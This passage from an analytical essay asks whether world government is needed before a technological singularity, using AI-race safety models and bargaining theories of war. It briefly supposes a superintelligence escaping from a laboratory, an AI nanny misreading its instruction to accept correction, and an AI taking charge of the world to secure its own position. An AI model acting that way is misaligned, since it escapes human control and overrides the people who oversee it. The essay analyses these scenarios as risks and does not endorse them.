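Some critics told him that the plan would need a world government, and he partly agreed. It would require either much closer cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party building the nanny and installing it without asking everybody else, and he found both conceivable. He seems not to have asked how other states would respond to someone installing a ruler over them. Yet he relies on their rivalry elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would probably treat this as an opportunity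 rather than an example. Governments with that attitude might well attack a nanny project before it was finished.

If the nanny worked, it would probably prevent both great-power war and internal war, since it could watch everyone and outthink any rebel. The outcome would then depend on its goals. According to *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals remain good for humanity. Goertzel thought a machine's goals would be far easier to keep stable if it did not radically improve itself. He may be right, but stable goals can still be the wrong ones. He would tell the machine to listen to people who thought it had misread its goals, though he admits it might misread that instruction too. In a later journal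 version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allowed for a nanny that would prevent the singularity for ever, so its rule might be permanent.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, put the case most bluntly in *The International Governance of AI*: "We unite or we fight." He assumes that people and nations always act in their own interest, so an arms race will follow unless someone works to prevent it. He expects very powerful AI between about 2040 and 2060. Whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and a war fought with the weapons of that period might end humanity. He therefore wants a global body that would choose which future to aim for and detect any state secretly stockpiling AI or preparing to attack.

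The slogan leaves out what happened in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union ran an arms race for four decades without uniting or fighting each other directly in a major war. A race for superintelligence might be harder to survive, but Faggella needs a separate argument for that. His premise about self-interest also makes unity difficult, because states would join only if it served their interests. He accepts much of this, and he writes that united governance may be impossible without a war and may still be impossible after one.

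Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to set out what someone would need to know before supporting a world government. His blog post *Singleton* starts from the view that a world government would reduce most large risks to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and badly regulated AI. The exception is the risk of a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which the economist Bryan Caplan also stressed. So the decision depends on whether a world government would reduce the other risks by more, in total, than it would raise the risk of tyranny.

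Armstrong notes that most arguments about how to design a world government do not help us decide whether to have one. For example, a fully transparent government may be less likely to become a tyranny than a secretive one, but this matters to the decision only if the transparent one is safe enough to be worth having and the secretive one is not.

He set a low standard for success, a world government at least as good as any developed democracy of his day. From what he called a very informal look at history, he thought that dictatorships are not very stable, that governments are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that a severe turn for the worse becomes unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If he is right about violent change, a world government that came to power through war would be especially likely to become a tyranny. But he also saw that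 his examples fit badly, because a world government would have no rivals and no large, modern democracy has ever been cut off from the rest of the world.

A reader of the post raised the problem of internal war, which nearly all of these writers do not discuss. Existing governments face wars of secession, revolutions and ethnic violence, and the reader asked why a world government, whose population would be more diverse than any country's today, would escape them.

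### Whether a singularity needs unity

The claim that humanity must unite before a singularity can mean that a singularity cannot happen in a divided world, that it could happen there but would not go safely, or, as a prediction, that it will itself unite humanity. People often shift from one meaning to another, although the evidence for each is different.

None of the writers above clearly holds that a divided world cannot reach a singularity. Goertzel and Faggella worry about nearly the reverse, that rivals will reach one too soon. Rivals can race without a common government, because each has its own reasons to continue. This fits the record up to 2026, in which rival companies in rival countries have built the most capable systems and their governments have not united.

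The existing agreements are modest. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed an American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's economic model of the last stage of the race, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research they would take 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a published scenario, but the direction of the effect matters here, and in this model coordination delays the singularity.

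A great-power war could still keep a divided world from reaching a singularity by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, or the data centres and power stations that AI depends on. But this means only that a singularity needs some years without such a war, which states in anarchy have often managed. War could also speed up research. Goertzel mentions the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as an example of what people can do when they want to win.

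### A model of the race

The claim that a singularity cannot go *safely* without unity is much more plausible. Its best-known formal support is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which competing teams give up safety to gain speed.

Each of n teams is trying to build the first powerful AI. A team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Differences in capability mostly decide who wins when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

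A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because both would succeed with probability s and the team loses e when the rival is the one that succeeds. The gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is the extra chance of a disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

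se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a team that starts from complete safety and cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005, so it makes the cut. Both teams keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain from another such cut has fallen to 0.005 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off if neither had cut anything. The risk rises to 80% with five teams and drops to zero with two teams and half the enmity (e = 0.5).

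The result also depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. In one version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks. In another, every team knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until it is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it. If enmity is at its maximum and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The table gives the risk of disaster with µ = 2, where skill matters more than in the first example.

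| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all these cases, more teams, more enmity and more information make a disaster more likely. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, but the other two results have exceptions. More information can reduce the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% with full information and 56% when each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

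A single team would have no rivals and so no reason to cut safety, which is probably the clearest formal argument for unity in this literature. But n is the number of teams, not states. Five companies could still race recklessly in a united world, and two hostile states could in principle share one project. The results on enmity also suggest that separate rivals can become much safer by caring less about who wins. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing discoveries as well as merging teams.

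The model also covers accidents but not war. A team that is about to lose can only go faster; it cannot bomb the leader's data centres or threaten to. With e at 1, a government would consider its rival's success as bad as a disaster, and a nuclear-armed government with that view seems unlikely to accept defeat calmly. The model therefore leaves out the main way a race between great powers could cause a war, so its percentages can't be used for h in the break-even sum.

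People may not behave like the teams in the model either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

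The opponent's choice in the previous round did predict an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the players were volunteers competing for small sums, not governments. But the experiment somewhat supports the idea that rivalry makes people careless even when the danger to themselves is high.

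### Restraint without a world state

Assadi asks more broadly what could stop competition from pushing the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had decided on this. A race to superintelligence could be similar if most of the racers would rather not run it.

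He names three conditions that could each restrain such competition: a world government, which could ban dangerous practices even if they gave an advantage; strong coordination among many separate powers; and a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community ignore its competitors and still survive. If any one of these is enough, a world state is one solution among several.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound. On the assumption that competition will decide the future if all three conditions are missing, the chance that it does so is at least

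P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

With made-up values of 80%, 70% and 75%, the result is 42%. Someone who thinks a world government is very unlikely can still be hopeful if one of the other two chances of failure is small. The formula covers competition in general, so it doesn't directly give the chance of war.

The fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, is his main example of coordination without a ruler. He takes it from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. If everyone fishes as much as they like, the fish may run out, and many economists assumed that only the state or private ownership could prevent this. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the water into spots, far enough apart that boats would not get in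 each other's way, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so over the year everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

A fisher at Alanya could probably see a neighbour in the wrong spot, and one day's cheating would have done little harm. A state that secretly trained a superintelligence might be much harder to catch and could gain a permanent advantage. States sometimes coordinate on a large scale. Assadi mentions that they succeeded in limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but nobody expected to dominate the world by making those chemicals.

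Technology may or may not help with checking. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate to expert readers but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

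Some recent models give more reason for hope about coordination than the 2013 one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest with no authority above them. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one happens may depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

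Openness helps in this model, whereas it usually hurts in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. The difference seems to come from timing. In the 2013 model each team chooses once, and knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut safety. In the newer model firms can respond to each other throughout the race. A firm can hold back while it sees its rival doing the same, but if capabilities stay hidden for a while, the rival can build up a lead before anyone notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result. When the danger is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others stop, and poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up. Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to restraint, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself tends to make states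 more secretive.

Whether states race depends partly on which kind of problem they face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so only an outside enforcer or a change in the rewards can stop them. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to pause as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work that places the race for superintelligence in the second group, because racing increases the danger of both great-power war and loss of control over the machines. If that is right, states need good evidence about one another more than they need a common government. But it holds only if leaders believe in the danger, because a government that thinks it can win safely is still in a prisoner's dilemma, or thinks it is.

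Restraint also has to cover nearly everyone. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three laboratories race (in the same scenario as the 18 months) and about 4% under a common rule. If only one laboratory slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller. A treaty body with real powers over AI might be enough to bind all competitors to a common rule, without a world state.

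Assadi is least sure about defence. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nobody knows whether future weapons will similarly favour the defender. A strong defence would make conquest less tempting and so reduce the risk of war, but it would offer less protection against accidents. A state that could stop every foreign missile might still be defenceless against a superintelligence that had escaped from a laboratory abroad.

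### Whether a singularity would unite the world

In his 2005 note, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, the same kind of trend that Wendt relies on. He also thought that AI could give one power a decisive lead, and that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to run. But he set no date, and he noted that cryptography could make central control harder.

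One reason for doubt, according to Assadi, is that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A trend towards larger units could stop at two or three. But he thinks a singularity could change this by letting one country grow much faster than the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today to, say, 95%. That is probably too high, because if the country grew relative to everyone else by the same factor as Britain did, about 17, its share would reach roughly 75%.

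Even that might not be enough to unite the world. Britain used its lead to build a vast empire but never ruled the other great powers. North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but far more political influence than this suggests, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Several countries might also go through a singularity at about the same time, leaving none with an overwhelming lead.

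Others expect AI itself to unite the world. CWPS (2025), in a blog post on world government, calls this nearly inevitable because an AI would want to make both the world and its own position more stable. This is possible, but it assumes that one AI, or a group of AIs with the same aims, ends up in charge. If rival states each have a superintelligence that serves them faithfully, these AIs might continue the rivalry.

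The prediction also gives little support to people who use it to argue that humanity should unite now. If unity comes only after someone has built a superintelligence, it comes too late to slow the race or prevent a war during it. And if one state imposes that unity, its rivals have a reason to stop that state while they still can.

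## What bargaining models say about war and a common enforcer

A state that fears a rival's future strength could attack now or negotiate. War harms both sides, so there should be terms that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fail to find them, and political scientists have since built many mathematical models of bargaining around his answer. The models matter for world government because some obstacles to a deal would disappear under a common authority, while others would remain or get worse.

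### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole province, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. So any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both states than fighting.

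In general, if A wins with probability p and war does damage worth a to A and b to B, both prefer peace when A's share is between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, which equals the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result depends on three assumptions. Each side must have a true probability of winning, even if the leaders don't know it. The leaders must not enjoy gambling, meaning that they like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The two sides must also be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks these assumptions are fairly undemanding, although he allows that Hitler may have been a gambler.

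This is a problem for the simplest argument for world government. Many supporters have reasoned, as Waltz did in 1959, that wars happen because nothing prevents them. Fearon agrees that anarchy leaves states free to fight, but that doesn't explain why they would fight over a dispute when they could settle it with less loss. Anyone arguing that a common government would prevent wars has to identify what stops states from reaching a deal and show that the government would remove it.

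### Secrets and bluffs

Leaders know more than their rivals do about their own armies and how much they would sacrifice. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would do B damage worth 0.3 of the province and a 40% chance that the damage would be worth only 0.1. If A demands 0.7 of the province, B has no reason to fight in either case. If A demands 0.9, B gives in if the damage would be 0.3 but fights if it would be 0.1. Since A expects a payoff of 0.5 from war, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average, more than the 0.7 it could get safely. A rational A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% chance of war.

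A can't find out how much war would hurt B just by asking, because B gets better terms if A thinks B is ready to fight, and so would give the same answer whatever the truth. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army or staking its leaders' reputation on standing firm. Such steps are convincing partly because they make war more likely.

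In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluster. Fearon's other example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not reveal its plan of attack without ruining the plan.

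A common government would not automatically solve this problem, since regions and political factions also keep secrets and bluff. Inspectors or technology might help. For example, Assadi writes that the United States cannot easily prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would help the attacker. Cryptography might one day let a state prove such a fact and reveal nothing else. But he doubts that anyone can know yet whether future technology will do more to make honesty or deception easier.

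Better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see "any way of accommodating him".

The models can show what would raise or lower the yearly risk of war, but not how large that risk is, and this limit matters for the break-even sum. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given crisis ends in war is largely a matter of chance.

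### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. If each side can get only all or nothing, there may be no settlement between 0.5 and 0.7.

Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but unconvincing in practice, because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. In Powell's example, a lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than a war with the same odds. But the loser still has an army, so it may refuse to accept the result.

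The highest office in a world government would be a prize of this sort. Elections let rivals take turns holding it, but they keep the peace only if the losers believe there will be another election.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell's lottery fails because of a commitment problem, a situation in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be relied on to keep it later. Here anarchy does help explain war, because there is no court to hold states to their promises.

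An advantage in attacking first can create such a problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will now hold back only if it gets more than 0.65 of the province. B needs more than 0.45, which leaves less than 0.55 for A, so no division satisfies both. Both would still prefer an even-handed truce to a war in which neither had the advantage of striking first, but neither can safely trust the other to keep the truce. A peaceful division is impossible whenever the gap between A's two chances of winning is larger than the total cost of war, here 0.2.

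Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even the leaders of 1914, many of whom greatly overrated the value of attacking first, had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the greater danger is that it narrows the range of possible deals and leaves less room for mistakes. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, following Powell, it also works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

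Concessions can cause trouble for a similar reason. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns might have given them up to avoid a war, but they feared that he would use the stronger position this gave him to demand more.

In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that two states never fight over such things if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. One state may still give up a great deal, little by little. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a large jump in power, perhaps because it includes a mountain pass. In one version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only if a concession would shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

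This suggests that states might be able to hand over their armies to a common authority peacefully if they did it in small steps. This is less clear for nuclear weapons, because a state with a few hundred missiles may be able to retaliate after any attack but would suddenly lose that ability below some smaller number.

### When decline leads to war

The most important commitment problem for a bid for world unity is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when starting such a war is rational.

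Now suppose the province yields benefits worth 1 every year. A's chance of winning a war is p this year but only q from next year on. A values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit today, so 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − d). War reduces A's expected benefit by a share k of the prize every year, starting this year.

If A fights now, it can expect

(p − k)/(1 − d).

If it waits, the most that B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. B may promise to be generous in later years too, but once B is stronger, it has no reason to give A more than A could get by fighting, which will be q − k a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

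1 + d(q − k)/(1 − d).

A fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition for preventive war:

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + k).

If p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11, and A fights if q falls below about 0.54. For example, A fights if q falls to 0.1, which makes the left-hand side 0.51, but waits if q falls only to 0.55, which makes it 0.105.

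On these figures, a small decline is therefore enough to cause war, but this depends on who gets the benefit of avoiding one. B gets all of it in the version above, whereas in Powell's version the declining state, A, makes the offers and gets all of it. If B would also lose 0.1 a year by fighting, A can keep q + 0.1 a year after its decline.

| A's later chance of winning (q) | Value to A of fighting now | Value of waiting if B takes the benefit of peace | Value of waiting if A takes it |
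|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.0 | 5.05 | 6.85 |

In Powell's version, A fights only if q falls below about 0.34. Under his rule, when both sides are very patient, A fights only if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than the share of the prize that war would destroy divided by the share that would survive. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the drop must exceed 25 percentage points. Real negotiations probably fall somewhere between the two versions.

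Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Neither state is greedy, mistaken or afraid of attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a blog post at Political Violence at a Glance, points out that both states would prefer a guarantee from the rising one, but both know it would be worthless once that state was dominant.

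The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly have promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, and that misjudging their rivals helped bring it about.

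The formula applies only while q is at least as large as k, because B cannot leave A with less than nothing. If k is larger than p, A would rather give up the whole province than fight for it, however q changes. This is more or less Waltz's case for nuclear deterrence, since the losses from a full nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any prize.

Russell's ultimatum makes sense in these terms. During the American nuclear monopoly, k was relatively low for the United States, and q was about to fall. After 1949, k rose with every new Soviet weapon. Yet the United States did not attack while it had the chance, so the condition at best identifies when a state is tempted to attack. American leaders may have expected a smaller decline or a more damaging war than Russell did, or thought an attack would be wrong.

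Powell adds that even when power isn't shifting, a state might fight in order to stop paying for deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In Powell's model of two very patient states, at least one prefers war if war would destroy a smaller fraction of their resources than they spend on arms. For example, if they spend 12% on arms and war would destroy 10%, peace fails even if the attacker has no advantage.

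*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Monteiro, argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from a decision to build new weapons, not from economic growth. A state has a reason not to start a weapons programme if others can see it in time and threaten to attack. The danger comes from programmes that others cannot see, because a suspicious state may attack on weak evidence. In such cases, inspection might prevent war even without an authority strong enough to punish anyone.

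*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the bargaining model to states that race to build superintelligence, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between people and AI systems.

### Leaders who gain more than their people

So far each state has acted like one person, but the people who decide on war may keep much of the gain and bear few of the losses. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country stands to lose. A leader with a bias of 1 has the same incentives as the country.

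For example, two equally rich countries might have an equal chance of winning a war. War would cost each of them 10% of its wealth, and the loser would also hand over 40% of its wealth to the winner. Each country would then expect to gain 20% (half of 40%) and lose 30% (the 10% cost plus half of 40%). An unbiased leader would keep the peace, but a leader with a bias of 2 would count the gains double, as 40%, and want war.

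If only one leader is biased, the other country can still buy him off. On average it would lose 10% of its wealth by fighting, so it will pay up to that much for peace. A payment of 5% is enough to satisfy him because he also counts the payment double. If both leaders have a bias of 2, both want war and no payment can prevent it.

Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always settle if treaties are binding. Without binding treaties, even unbiased leaders may fight, because a country that has taken a payment can still attack. Jackson and Morelli suggest that leaders' bias may help to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased. But citizens don't always want an unbiased leader, because an aggressive one can extract payments from other countries. In the model, at least one of the two countries will choose such a leader if payments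 are possible.

A world government could make treaties binding, but its leaders could still be biased. Its rulers and generals might prefer fighting to compromise if they kept the spoils of putting down a rebellious region while the region's people and ordinary soldiers bore the costs.

### What an enforcer changes

The preventive-war example shows the gain from a common enforcer. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Without an enforcer, A attacks, and fighting is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, counting all future years. If an authority can hold B to a promise that A will get 0.6 of the benefits every year, the promise is worth 6 to A and leaves B with 4. Both do better than in a war, so A has no reason to attack.

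Companies do something similar when they take a contract dispute to an arbitrator. Powell notes that this saves them the cost of going to court, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. If states could make binding promises, they could also use lotteries and other ways of sharing a prize that cannot be divided. An authority that could reliably stop any attack might reduce states' need for armies, and so their temptation to fight to escape the cost of arms.

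However, the authority has to be able to enforce the promise after power shifts. By then, B would win nine wars out of ten against A and could take nearly the whole province if nobody stopped it. A court without the force to stop B would only delay the war. The authority must therefore be able to defeat, or at least badly hurt, the strongest member, and perhaps several members together.

### The enforcer as the largest prize

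A group that captured a force that strong could take far more than one province, and could rewrite every bargain the force was supposed to protect. In these models, Waltz's fear that states would prepare for a world civil war is another commitment problem, because all groups may benefit from a neutral enforcer, but none can credibly promise to keep it neutral if they gain control of it.

A small sum shows how much trust this requires. Suppose A can either fight now, which is worth 5, or disarm in return for 0.6 of the benefits every year. If the enforcer stays neutral for ever, disarming is worth 6. But suppose that every year after the first there is some chance that B's supporters will take control of the enforcer and leave A with nothing from then on. Disarming becomes worse than war if that chance is above about 2.2% a year. At 5% a year, it is worth only about 4.1. (This leaves out the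 chance that A's own supporters might take control, which would make A keener to disarm and B more reluctant.)

Joining such a union is a large and sudden shift in power, because a state that gives up its army has almost no chance of winning a later war. The preventive-war condition therefore applies to the union. A state that doubts the enforcer's neutrality and expects others to force it to join may do better to fight while it still has an army.

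One remedy, proposed by Deudney, is to make control of the government less valuable. Powell gives this idea some formal support. He models a country in which one faction holds power and has to give the other some minimum share of the country's resources. The ruling faction may choose a foreign war if victory would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. Suppose the country has a 60% chance of winning, war would destroy 20% of the resources, and victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in office from 50% to 90%. The faction would choose war if it could keep all the resources while in office, but it would settle if it had to give its opponents at least about 24% of them.

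The model is about wars between states, but the reasoning seems to apply within a union too. A faction that would still live well out of office has less reason to risk a war over who governs. But the guarantee that losers will keep their share is another promise that someone has to enforce.

### Why civil wars are hard to settle

Evidence from civil wars suggests that this difficulty is serious. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Most civil wars ended when one side was destroyed, driven out or forced to surrender.

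Two states can make peace and each keep its army behind its own border, but the sides in a civil war usually have to live under one government, so at least one of them must give up its forces. That side is most vulnerable just afterwards, when it can no longer make the other keep the rest of the agreement. In the cases Walter studied, talks always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the sides' aims, beliefs or ethnic groups, and usually failed if none did.

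Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that were likely to last anyway, so their guarantees may matter less than this suggests. But the pattern is what we would expect from the commitment problem, and it counts against a world state, because in a civil war that divided the whole world, there would be no outside power to guarantee a settlement.

Civil wars also tend to last longer than wars between states. Powell reports Fearon's count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, only six lasted five years or more. Ignorance cannot easily explain the long civil wars because, as Fearon observes, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination after a few years.

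Powell argues that Fearon's explanation of these civil wars rests on shifting power. For example, a government weakened by a crisis may offer a rebel region self-rule, but the rebels know that it will want control back when it recovers, so they may prefer to keep fighting while it is weak. A world government would face the same suspicion whenever it offered concessions to a region in revolt.

These figures cover how civil wars end and how long they last, not how often they start. A strong and fair world government might have very few civil wars. But the break-even sum treats all wars as equally bad, so it overstates the case for union if wars inside a world polity would be longer and harder to settle than wars between great powers.

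### Whether states can manage without an enforcer

Since an enforcer has such large drawbacks, it matters whether states can make promises believable in other ways, such as through reputation. Jackson and Morelli note that a state that deals with many others over time may keep its word because it wants future payments. But reputation offers little protection against conquest because, as Fearon points out, repeated dealings cannot make states cooperate if one betrayal can eliminate the victim for good.

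A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This works for land and money, which states can transfer, but is harder with things like a skilled population.

Another idea Assadi discusses is for states to place large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. In the example above, B would gain 0.6 a year by breaking its promise after A's chance of winning had fallen to 0.1. That gain is worth 6 over all future years, so B would have to deposit more than six times the prize's yearly value, and somebody would have to keep the money out of B's reach. Assadi also mentions robots that rivals could build together to enforce their agreements, but as the warhead-inspection contest showed, each side might have good reason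 to fear that the other had tampered with the design.

States may also protect each other through alliances. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose modelled a world without an enforcer, in which a coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else. They concluded that many states could survive in such a world.

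Suppose three states have 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's resources. Any two can destroy the third, but the weakest can protect itself by offering the strongest 10% of the world's resources in exchange for peace, which brings the strongest to exactly half. The strongest state cannot expect to gain more by fighting, because the middle state would never help it pass the halfway mark and then be at its mercy. The two smaller states now have the other half between them and a strong reason to defend each other.

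A state is safe in this model if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one, which small states often cannot do. If three states have 30% each and a fourth has 10%, the fourth can never change the outcome, because any two large states already have a majority, while one large state and the small one do not. The large states can then divide it up. The great powers can therefore survive even if they conquer their neighbours and wars are frequent.

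In a 1986 model, R. Harrison Wagner found that systems of two to five states could be stable, meaning that no state was eliminated, and that for each number of states at least one distribution of power also brought peace. In a 1996 model of bargaining between two states, Powell found that war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power, whether or not the states are equally strong. If state A would win a war with probability 0.6 and already has 0.6 of a disputed province, neither side can gain by fighting. If A has only 0.4, it can credibly threaten war to get more, and war then becomes possible because states can keep secrets and bluff.

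Jackson and Morelli are less optimistic about alliances. When a small advantage in power greatly improves the chance of victory, they find that some group of countries can generally gain by regrouping, whatever the existing alliances. Large alliances can still be stable in weaker senses. When power makes little difference to who wins, countries have no reason to form alliances.

Together, these results suggest that great powers can survive for a long time without an enforcer, though not that they will always be at peace. The main threat to their survival is rapid change. In the model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, a state that gained more than half of the world's resources before the others could react would be able to defeat them all.

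### When the models favour unity

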